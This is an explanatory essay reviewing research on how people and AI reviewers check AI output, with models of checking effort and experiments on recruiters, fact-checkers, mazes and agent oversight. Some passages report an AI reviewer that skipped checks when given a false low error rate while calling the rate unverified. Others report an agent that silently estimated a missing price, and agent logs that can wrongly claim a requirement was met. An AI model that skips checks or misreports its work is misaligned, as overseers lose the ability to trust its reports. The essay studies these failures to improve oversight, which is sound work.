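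Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI gives 30% from the same shadow. If the radiologist treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, it seems to support disease because it is well above 10%. But the radiologist has already counted the shadow, so the AI's lower estimate may be a reason to lower their own. In the experiment, participants' estimates rose when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, whereas correct reasoning would on average have lowered them.

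The explanation that best fits the data combines two errors, double counting and underweighting. Participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence a weight of 0.88, when the correct weight for both was 1. Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because a person who adjusts their judgment too little in the right direction still becomes more accurate.

In Krass's (2025) interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the study, proposes training the AI on information that the user isn't already using. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, a summary of a talk by Moehring and another researcher, adds that a slightly weaker AI of this kind can sometimes improve the team's results. The radiology experiment didn't test such an AI, but it found that participants' average error fell by 4%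 when they had the clinical history, which the AI never saw, as well as the X-ray.

The mathematical model in Amin, Bennouna and colleagues' paper makes it possible to see what the proposal could achieve. A user and an AI both estimate an unknown quantity from a pool of clues. The strength of their evidence is its precision, meaning 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let P₀ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, P_H that of the user's clues, P_A that of the AI's, and r the share of the AI's clues that the user already has. For a user who treats all the AI's clues as new, working through the equations shows that the AI's advice does harm when

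P_A < (2r − 1)(P₀ + P_H).

If the overlap is half or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the advice never does harm on average. If the overlap is more than half, a weak AI makes the user's decisions worse, but a stronger one may help.

The table applies this to two invented AIs, with P₀ = 1 and P_H = 4. The entries below the first two rows are average squared errors, so lower is better. The user alone scores 0.200.

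| | Stronger AI | Weaker AI |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the AI's evidence | 3 | 2 |
| Overlap with the user's evidence | 90% | 0% |
| AI alone | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| User who double counts | 0.209 | 0.143 |
| User who combines the evidence correctly | 0.197 | 0.143 |

The weaker AI is a much better partner, which is consistent with the proposal. Most of its advantage comes from giving the user new information, which would help a perfectly rational person just as much. Avoiding double counting contributes less, since teaching the user to combine evidence correctly would cut the error with the stronger AI only from 0.209 to 0.197. A developer also needs a source of new information, so an AI that avoids what the radiologist can see might have little to offer when nearly everything relevant is in one image.

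The right remedy may also differ between professions. Moehring told Krass that in a separate experiment, fact-checkers used an AI poorly mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. They sometimes overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

### Language models are a harder case

All of these experiments used narrow tasks, usually with two possible answers and one kind of input. A language model's errors are harder to learn. A request to a chatbot has no short list of visible features like colour and shape, and the same model can write good code and then miscount the items in a list. It can also answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Working with a chatbot therefore combines many features with errors on both sides of any simple rule, the conditions in which workers in the Marvin game did worst.

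Little is known about whether people nevertheless learn to predict these failures. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* described comparisons of different patterns of AI error as still rare. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to generative AI. Moehring told Krass that these tools have no natural standard for how a person should combine their own judgment with the AI's output, which makes misuse harder to measure.

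Developers could tell users about an AI's failures instead of leaving users to discover them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes short statements, based on the developer's testing, of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. For a chatbot, a statement might give the error rate on questions about images. It would need to be specific enough to change what a user checks, and the developer would need to recheck it after every update.

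## How much checking is worth doing as errors become rarer

A user who knows how often an AI is wrong still has to decide how long to spend looking for its mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* applies search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s, to this decision. A crew hunting for a submarine has to decide when a patch of sea is no longer worth searching, and someone checking an AI's draft for errors has much the same problem.

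### When checking stops paying

Suppose that a draft contains an error with probability q, and that an error takes κ minutes to find on average if there is one. If a steady search is as likely to succeed in one minute as in the next, the chance of finding the error within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ).

With κ = 5, a checker finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. A low κ means the work is easy to check.

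Repairing an error costs R minutes. An error that escapes costs c minutes later on, often of someone else's time. The expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is

V + q·s(V)·R + q·(1 − s(V))·c.

To find the best V, compare one more minute of checking with what that minute is likely to save. After V minutes, the chance that an error is present and still undiscovered is q·exp(−V/κ). The next minute uncovers such an error with a probability of about 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R. Checking therefore pays as long as

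q·exp(−V/κ)·(c − R)/κ > 1.

If this fails at V = 0, the user shouldn't check at all. That happens when q is below

q† = κ/(c − R).

If q is above q†, the user should check for κ·ln(q/q†) minutes. This lowers the chance of an undiscovered error to q†, so the share of finished work with an error is the same however often the AI was wrong initially.

The table uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped error wastes ten hours and q† is about 0.85%.

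| AI accuracy | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Errors in finished work | Expected cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.8 | 96% | 0.85% | 22.8 |
| 90% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| 95% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% | 14.4 |
| 99% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 |
| 99.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.50% | 3.0 |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 80% to 99% saves the user time but leaves the finished work no more accurate. The catch rate drops from 96% to 15% even though the user checks as much as is worthwhile throughout, so a low catch rate with a very accurate AI doesn't by itself show carelessness. Making errors easier to find does improve the finished work. Halving κ from 5 minutes to 2.5 would also halve q†.

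The time worth spending on checking depends on the logarithm of the error rate. Each tenfold fall in the error rate reduces that time by about 2.3κ minutes, so going from 90% to 99% accuracy saves as much checking time as going from 99% to 99.9%, provided the stakes are high enough that checking is still worthwhile at 99.9%.

Making an AI more accurate also can't eliminate the review time built into a workflow. In a sample from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a version of the work. *Counting the Bandages* points out that if someone reviews every output, even a flawless AI that works instantly can make the job at most 3.7 times faster.

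A user who wants to stop checking needs evidence that the error rate is below q†. In the example, reaching 95% confidence takes 352 audited drafts in a row without an error.

### Giving up accuracy for easier checking

Suppose the same user is choosing between two AIs at the same stakes. One is 90% accurate, and finding an error in its work takes 5 minutes on average. The other is 95% accurate, but finding an error takes an hour.

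| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Error rate below which checking doesn't pay | 0.85% | 10.2% |
| Minutes of checking | 12.3 | 0 |
| Expected minutes of repair | 0.9 | 0 |
| Expected minutes lost to escaped errors | 5.1 | 30 |
| Total | 18.3 | 30 |

The second AI's answers aren't worth checking, because finding an error takes an hour on average, which is too long when there is only a 5% chance that an answer contains one. All of its errors therefore end up in the finished work. The user loses less overall with the 90% accurate AI, although measuring only the user's working time would favor the second AI, because the user doesn't check or repair its answers.

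The hard-to-check AI takes less total time once its accuracy exceeds about 96.9%, because its errors then add less than 18.3 minutes per task on average. At that accuracy, 3.1% of its finished work would still contain an error, compared with 0.85% for the easier-to-check AI.

Much smaller differences in checkability can cancel a gain in accuracy. A 95% accurate AI loses its advantage over the 90% accurate one if its errors take more than about 7.5 minutes to find, compared with 5 for the other. Halving the error rate therefore makes up for roughly a 50% increase in the time needed to find an error. If an escaped error causes a loss of less than about 294 minutes, a little under half the figure in the example, the hard-to-check AI is the better choice, because the extra errors that escape do too little harm to justify the checking that the other AI needs.

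### Trusting the AI too much

These figures assume that the user knows the true error rate. If a user who still does some checking believes that errors are m times rarer than they are, the share of errors in the finished work rises by a factor of m, and the expected cost rises by

κ(m − 1 − ln m).

Suppose the user of the 90% accurate AI thinks it is 99% accurate, so m = 10. They check each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and may well feel more productive. But errors remain in 8.5% of the finished work, and the expected time lost to checking and errors combined rises by 33.5 minutes to 51.8.

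This over-trust makes the easy-to-check AI worse than the hard-to-check one, which costs only 30. The two are equal when the user believes the 90% accurate AI is about 98% accurate. Over-trusting the hard-to-check AI does no further damage because its user wasn't going to check anyway. So giving up accuracy for checkability makes sense only if users know roughly how often the more checkable AI is wrong.

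Overestimating the error rate does less harm than underestimating it. A user who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are spends too long checking, but also catches more errors. With κ = 5, the net loss is 7 minutes.

### When the assumptions fail

The share of escaped errors stays constant only if the search is equally productive in every minute. *Counting the Bandages* also tested search curves in which the chance of finding an error rises or falls over time. Neither the constant share nor the logarithmic rule for checking time held for those curves. The harm from over-trust applies more generally. The paper proves that for any search curve, a user who underestimates the error rate checks no more than one who knows it, and lets through at least as many errors.

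The baseline also assumes that the user keeps reading for the planned time even after finding an error. If the user stops at the first error instead, a more accurate AI leaves slightly more errors in the finished work. Errors remain in 0.84% of finished work when the AI errs 2% of the time, and in 0.60% when it errs 30% of the time.

A bigger problem is that κ may rise as AIs improve, because the obvious errors could disappear first. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, adds that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so highly accurate output can take more effort to verify. If κ rose from 5 to 7.5 minutes as accuracy went from 90% to 95%, the improvement would bring almost no benefit. The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that every repair works.

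### A test on AI reviewers

*Counting the Bandages* tested part of the model on the AI reviewer mentioned earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5, by planting errors in the company briefs it checked. A full check of nine lines was worth doing only if the stated error rate was above 4.5%. When the reviewer was given the true rate, its checking rose with that rate, but less gradually than the model predicts. In 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine lines or none. It usually checked nothing at an error rate of 2%, checked everything about half the time at 5%, and always checked everything at 10% or more.

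Partial checks would have had some value, since a single lookup caught about a third of the errors in another part of the experiment. But a full check of nine lookups caught all of them, so the experiment couldn't test the prediction that a constant share of errors escapes.

The researcher then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. By the values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused a loss of 135 minutes. Warning it to treat the 3% rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

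The AI reviewer corrected the figure whenever it opened a line that exposed the mistake, so errors escaped only when it opened no such line. This is good evidence that a false error rate can make an AI reviewer stop looking. It is not direct evidence about people, who may get bored, skim or overlook an error on the page in front of them. Other researchers have measured human effort in separate experiments.

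### Who bears the cost of a mistake

The user in the checking model takes into account all the harm from an escaped error, but an employee may bear only part of it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) considers a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and can then check the result or leave it unchecked. In the paper's main example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and a failure hurts the employer more than the worker.

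Suppose doing the task by hand takes the worker 2 points of effort. By the paper's formulas, a worker who can't detect the AI's errors gains by handing the task over, scoring 3.1 points instead of 2.5, while the employer's score falls from 6.9 to 4.9. A worker who checks well enough that catching 59% of the AI's errors is worth the effort also hands the task over, but the employer's score then rises to 8.6. Neither worker is biased or mistaken about the AI. Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in checking ability can make a worker switch abruptly from one way of working to another.

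An employer could try to fix this by paying for accuracy. Let the pay be w for correct work and nothing for wrong work. Checking costs the employee e in effort and finds a share s of the errors. Without checking, the chance of being paid is 1 − q. With checking, it is 1 − q(1 − s). The difference is q·s, so checking is worth the employee's effort only if

w ≥ e/(q·s).

If e is $1 and s is 0.8, the pay must be at least $12.50 per item when 10% of the AI's answers are wrong. When 0.1% are wrong, the minimum rises to $1,250, because an employee who doesn't check will almost certainly be paid anyway.

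At that lower error rate, a check that takes a dollar of effort is worth doing if an escaped error costs more than $1,250. But when an employer has to pay $1,250 per item to get that check done, the employer gains only if an escaped error costs more than about $1.56 million (assuming that unchecked output would cost next to nothing). If an escaped error costs between $1,250 and about $1.56 million, the check is worth the effort, but the employer does better without it.

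Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper of that name. According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, they conclude that rational managers may delay adopting better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

That last choice would give up accuracy for another reason, but the case for it looks weak on these numbers. If the less reliable AI has a 10% error rate and its checkers catch 80% of the errors, errors remain in 2% of the finished work. The AI with a 0.1% error rate leaves a twentieth as many with nobody checking it. The less reliable AI would produce better work only if its checkers caught more than 99% of its errors, and the employer would still have to pay them.

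The paradox also depends on pay never falling below zero. If the employer could fine the checker $1,250 for each missed error, a flat fee of $1.25 per item would cover the effort of checking and the occasional fine. Few employers can fine their staff this way, but courts can sanction lawyers for invented citations. The problem is therefore probably worse for low-paid reviewers than for professionals who sign their work.

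### Paying for vigilance without paying a fortune

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes Bastani and Cachon's result. It proves that, for a worker who doesn't mind risk, payments linear in the number of correct answers must grow at least in proportion to 1/q to sustain a given level of effort. Such payments include bonuses per correct answer and random spot checks. Under more complicated rules that base pay only on observed accuracy, the required payment still grows without limit as the AI's errors disappear.

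But the guarantee for these more general rules is much weaker. Pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/q, again assuming a worker who doesn't mind risk. When errors fall from 10% to 0.1%, 1/q rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

Paying by the batch can greatly reduce the payment needed to make checking worthwhile. Suppose the employer pays a lump sum only if 1,000 items in a row are all correct. At an error rate of 0.1%, an unchecked batch has a 37% chance of being perfect and a checked one has an 82% chance. A prize of about $2,220 is then enough to make $1,000 worth of checking worthwhile. The average payment is about $1.80 per item, compared with $1,250 under the simple scheme. For a batch of fixed size, the required payment would still grow without limit as the error rate approached zero. A diligent checker would also go unpaid for 18% of batches, and the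 employer would have to find out whether all 1,000 items were correct.

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The employer deliberately makes the AI's output wrong on a random share of tasks for which it already knows the right answer, and pays a bonus to anyone who supplies that answer. In an ordinary spot check, by contrast, the AI was probably right, so an employee who did nothing would probably pass. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is $25, a checker who finds 80% of errors earns an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $25 = $1 per task, which is just enough to cover the effort, and the cost doesn't rise as the AI improves.

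The scheme fails if people can recognize planted errors without doing the work. Employers can reuse real AI mistakes that someone has already corrected, which look natural, but a very accurate AI makes few of them. Yin and colleagues report that their full method, which also selects the most informative items to label, cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. These savings come from simulations that assume a link between effort and accuracy, so they aren't evidence of how real workers respond. Planted errors also don't make checking worthwhile when q is below q†, because the vigilance then costs the employer more than the errors it prevents.

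Predictable errors could reduce the employer's payments further. If an AI is wrong 0.1% of the time but all its errors fall in a recognizable 1% of cases, the error rate in those cases is 10%. The employer then must pay $12.50 for correct work on those cases and can leave the rest unchecked. Knowledge at Wharton likewise advises organizations to favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Cachon told Wharton Human AI Research that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will help, which is consistent with the formula, in which w falls in proportion to e.

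Firms can encourage care with authority as well as money. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by the economist Susan Athey and co-authors in which a firm may let people make the final decision even when the AI would decide better, because having that authority motivates them to pay attention. In the model, a better AI can harm the firm by reducing human effort.

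None of these measures creates more time for checking. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

### When a larger AI lowers output

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) study workers who overestimate an AI and have many projects to complete. Each project takes a fixed set-up time plus the time the worker spends reviewing the AI's output. A project earns one point if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Longer reviews make success more likely but leave time for fewer projects.

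In the model, a larger AI fails less often. Its failure rate is exp(−αs), where s now stands for the AI's scale and α for how much scale helps with this kind of work. A larger AI always raises workers' output if they know α, but if they overestimate it, they may cut their reviews by too much.

Suppose they think α is twice its true value, so their estimate of the failure rate is the square of the true rate. Suppose also that set-up takes 9 hours and that an hour of review fixes 63% of the AI's failures. The model then gives these results for two AIs.

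| | Smaller AI | Larger AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's true success rate | 55% | 68% |
| Success rate the worker expects | 80% | 90% |
| Hours of review per project | 0.77 | 0 |
| Successful projects per 1,000 hours | 81 | 76 |
| The same, with accurate beliefs | 86 | 89 |

The larger AI is better by 13 percentage points, but the worker completes fewer successful projects with it because they overestimate it more. Their estimate of the failure rate is 2.2 times too low for the smaller AI and 3.2 times too low for the larger one. In the checking model, users who underestimate the failure rate by a constant factor lose time, but a better AI never leaves them worse off than its predecessor did. An upgrade can leave them worse off if it changes their checking habits. If users who had been checking a 90% accurate AI properly stop checking when it reaches 95%, their expected loss rises from 18.3 minutes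 to 30.

Qi and Wang suggest correcting workers' beliefs, or charging them part of the cost of running the AI so that they take on fewer projects and review each one more carefully. They doubt that experience alone will correct the beliefs, partly because AIs change so quickly and because people often learn whether an AI was right only when they follow its advice. Underestimating an AI is less dangerous in their model, because output still rises with scale, but more slowly.

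Overestimating the AI's accuracy does damage only within a certain range of accuracy. Once workers have stopped reviewing, they can't reduce their effort further, so improvements in the AI raise output again. In the example, output climbs back to 81 projects when the AI is right about 73% of the time. Above 90%, skipping review is the best policy even for a worker who judges the AI's accuracy correctly, because a failed project loses only its own reward. Where a failure does much more harm than a success does good, as in medicine, review would stay worthwhile at higher accuracy, and workers could still do harm by abandoning it too soon.

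## Experiments on how carefully people check

The models in the previous section predict that people will check less as an AI improves, and that some will check so little that their results get worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested these predictions on professional recruiters.

### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelancing site and sent each of them 44 job applications. They had to pick the candidates whose maths was good enough for a software job. Dell'Acqua built the applications from the records of people who took a numeracy test in an OECD survey, so every decision could be marked right or wrong. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

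About a quarter of the recruiters worked without AI. The others saw recommendations from an AI that was perfect, 85% accurate or 75% accurate, and were told in their instructions how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each one, and the other 32 counted. The table leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Its figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus the estimated effect of that AI.

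| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score on a ten-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that they were more accurate is much weaker. By a simple count of right and wrong decisions, they were one percentage point more accurate, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

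The ten-point scale also accounts for the recruiter's confidence. A right decision scores between 6 and 10 and a wrong one between 1 and 5, with scores of 10 and 1 for recruiters who said they were extremely confident. Recruiters using the 75% AI scored 0.21 points higher on this scale. Dell'Acqua treats the difference as significant, but it is borderline, with a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and for accuracy on the first four applications. Since the simple count of right decisions barely differed, much of the gap may come from recruiters being more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong.

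The paper's title also doesn't quite fit its results. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so by this measure the better AI didn't make people less attentive. The worse AI made people work harder, perhaps because they knew that a quarter of its recommendations were wrong.

The last row of the table lets us estimate how often recruiters caught the AI's mistakes. Each decision had only two options, so anyone who overrode a wrong recommendation was right. The figures then imply that recruiters overrode about half of the 85% AI's mistakes and about 95% of the 75% AI's. The 95% figure is hard to believe, because recruiters got only 72% of decisions right by themselves. Although it would strongly support the theory, it seems more likely to reflect a quirk in how the experiment recorded agreement with the AI.

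The perfect AI gave the best results by a wide margin, even though its users rejected about 15% of its recommendations after reading that it was right more than 99% of the time. The 85% AI working alone would have matched the perfect AI's users and beaten its own users by more than ten points. An employer who cared only about accuracy would use the 85% AI without recruiters. The case for the weaker AI applies only where a person has to make the decision, and even then it depends on one borderline result.

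### Fact-checkers and the function V(x)

Confident advice may make people put in less effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) examines whether an AI could therefore improve their decisions by withholding some of its information.

Their answer depends on a function they call V(x), which is the share of statements that people classify correctly after a calibrated AI reports that each has a probability x of being true. Someone who copied the AI would be right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Comparing V(x) with that probability shows where people improve on the AI and where they make things worse.

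In one experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements from a database of claims based on Wikipedia. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance at another $20.

When the AI was undecided, at x = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, well above the 50% they would get by copying it. When the AI was more confident, they did slightly worse than copying. At x = 0.81, for example, they were right about 79% of the time. So the best policy was to let the AI decide when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69 and to leave the other cases to people.

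The shape of the curve also determines whether the AI should hide any information. Suppose the AI gives half of a batch of statements a 50% chance of being true and the other half 90%. It could report those two figures, or report 70% for the whole batch, which would still be calibrated. People would get V(0.7) of the statements right with the single figure, and the average of V(0.5) and V(0.9) with the separate figures. If the curve is convex (bends upwards), the separate figures are at least as good. If people stopped checking as soon as the AI seemed fairly sure, the curve could bulge in the middle, and the single figure would be better.

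Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of a bulge. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided, but the evidence they gathered was hardly worse. The researchers estimated that the share of statements that people's own evidence would have settled correctly fell by only 0.1 percentage points when they saw the AI's probabilities. The largest loss was 2.7 points, on statements that the AI considered probably false. Better information from the AI more than made up for this.

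In a second stage, new participants worked under five policies, and the first-stage curve predicted the accuracy of each to within 1.6 percentage points. The table shows four of the policies, along with the AI working alone.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
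| AI when confident, otherwise people seeing its probability | 74.9% |

Almost all of the gain over the AI alone came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they still handled added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. When people judged every statement, they did better with the AI's help than without it, but not quite as well as the AI alone.

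The same curve can be used to estimate results for newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search alone classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. Under the best policy, people would still decide about 14% of the statements, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. People who saw Sol's probabilities and decided every statement would be right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% using GPT-4o. A better AI would thus make human decisions much more accurate, although giving people the final say would now lower accuracy by more than three points. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because 12 of 20 apparent errors that the researchers audited came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

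### Why the two studies differ

In both experiments, people put in less effort when they had more reason to trust the AI. The results differ on whether this drop in effort outweighs the benefit of better advice.

One likely reason is that the two groups had different information about the AI. The recruiters' instructions gave a single accuracy figure for all its recommendations and mentioned that its mistakes were on close calls. The fact-checkers saw a probability for each statement, so they could check less where the AI was nearly certain and more where it was unsure.

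The effect on time was also larger for recruiters. Those with the 85% AI spent nearly 40% less time than those with the 75% AI. Showing fact-checkers the AI's probabilities reduced their average time by only about 8%, from 48 to 45 seconds.

The fact-checking study was also far larger. Its second stage alone collected 80,000 judgments, while Dell'Acqua had about 40 recruiters in each group. Dell'Acqua's estimate of a one-point gap in correct decisions is uncertain enough that the true difference could be a few points in either direction.

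But the fact-checking result relies on the function V(x), which assumes that people respond only to the probability the AI reports for the case in front of them. Dell'Acqua was looking for a broader effect, in which an AI's good reputation makes people careless on every case. Agarwal and colleagues compared different ways of presenting the same AI, so they didn't test whether a better AI would have this effect, and their forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol assumes that it wouldn't. If Sol's users stopped checking even the statements it reported as uncertain, human decisions would be worse than the forecast, and the case for letting the AI decide would be stronger.

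There is good evidence that people check less, but weak evidence that a better AI leads to worse decisions. The case for trading accuracy for checkability also depends on how hard the AI's work is to check, which neither experiment varied.

### Mazes with the path drawn in

Many earlier experiments found that people accept an AI's wrong answers just as often whether or not it explains them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the explanations in those experiments saved people too little work. If an AI estimates the calories in a meal and lists its estimate for each ingredient, checking the list is about as hard as estimating the calories without it. People who want to save effort will then skip the check.

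The researchers tested this idea with 731 people in five studies. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, after a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path ran through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, which is 1 minus the catch rate.

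In the first study, the highlighted path made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could solve at a glance. It also made no difference at 25 by 25, although the researchers had predicted it would. At 50 by 50, it reduced over-reliance, and people's final answers were also more accurate. Solving a maze that large takes a long time, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is still fairly quick.

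Later studies varied how much effort checking took. Some participants got the path as a list of directions such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace on the maze. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to use. It also fell when correct answers paid more. Both results are consistent with the theory of optimal checking in the previous section. In the last study, participants also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to use and on explanations for harder mazes.

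This is the most direct evidence so far that people catch more errors when checking is easier. But the researchers gave every wrong path a visible fault, so a careful participant could always find it. A real AI can give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks correct. The next section covers attempts to train models whose wrong answers are easier to spot.

### Explanations that let people verify

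Fok claims more generally, based on past experiments, that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. An explanation counts as helping if the person and the AI together did better than either did alone.

Fok lists 29 results, on tasks from predicting reoffending to answering trivia questions. In five of them the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. In the other 24 the explanation did not let people verify the answer, usually because it only showed which features or words had influenced the AI. The team did better than either alone in only three of those 24, and in those three it also did so when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

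This clean split deserves some suspicion because "verifiable" is a matter of judgment, and Fok applied the label after the results were published. The five successes also came from tasks that suit checking, such as mazes and factual questions, so the pattern may reflect the tasks as much as the explanations. That would fit Fok's view that most tasks in this research, including forecasts of what a person will do, don't allow easy verification with any explanation. A developer couldn't make an AI checkable on those tasks by improving its explanations.

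Fok gives two reasons why an explanation that merely describes the AI's reasoning tends to fail. If the AI is wrong for a reason that sounds sensible, the user accepts the mistake. If it is right for a bad reason, the user rejects a correct answer or has to solve the problem from scratch. Fok also argues that, for a single decision, it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer. A justification the AI made up afterwards is just as useful if the user can confirm the answer with it.

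Whether an explanation lets a user verify an answer also depends on the question. Suppose a maze has three exits and the user wants to know which is nearest. A path drawn to one exit shows that it is reachable, but not that the other two are further away. To check that, the user would need the shortest path to each exit. Fok predicts this but does not test it. The same problem comes up whenever someone asks an AI for the best option or a complete list.

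### Checking an agent's work

Software agents, which carry out tasks by browsing websites and running code, get many requests of that kind. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such an agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, shows a written log of its steps along with screenshots.

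In the first study, participants ran the agent on three everyday tasks and could correct it as it worked. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them reached the right answer.

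The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart showed its steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. These figures are only suggestive because each summary was used with different tasks, and participants also took longest with the specification. Their written comments help to explain the flowchart's low rate. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan was little evidence that the agent had carried out each step correctly.

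In the third study, the researchers built the specification into the agent's log, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant step and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original | New |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Seconds to recognize a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

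The new interface's gain in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each kind of response imply that participants recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface. The gain came entirely from the correct answers, which two people rejected with the original interface and nobody rejected with the new one. People who missed an error were more confident that there was none when they used the new interface.

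With so few participants, the gain in speed could be chance, and the study could have missed a real improvement in the catch rate. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the interfaces. In the mazes, a line through a wall is proof of a mistake, but the new interface repeated the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. The interface made the log quicker to search but no more reliable. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete, which is also the problem with Fok's three exits.

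### What developers do in practice

Participants in these experiments knew they were supposed to look for mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) instead reports interviews with 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents at work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Most of the developers had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 worked at the same large technology company.

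They did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They listed actions it must never take, agreed on a plan with it and split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. Several put in this early effort partly to make the result easier to review. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. This may be partly because the tasks were small, which left little to watch.

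Developers did most of their checking at the end, and how much they checked depended on the stakes. One developer working on a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others let agents run freely on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code and there was so much of it. Whenever the agent fixed a problem, they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else.

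Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers used to check an agent's work. They judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas, they trusted the agent, sometimes with more confidence if a second agent agreed.

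Some of these shortcuts can reveal much more than others. Tests check what the code does, so they can expose errors the agent didn't report, but only errors someone thought to test for. A plan reveals much less, for the same reason as the flowchart. Interviews can't show how many mistakes each shortcut let through. The developers also mostly gave their agents small tasks, so the findings may not apply to agents that work alone for hours.

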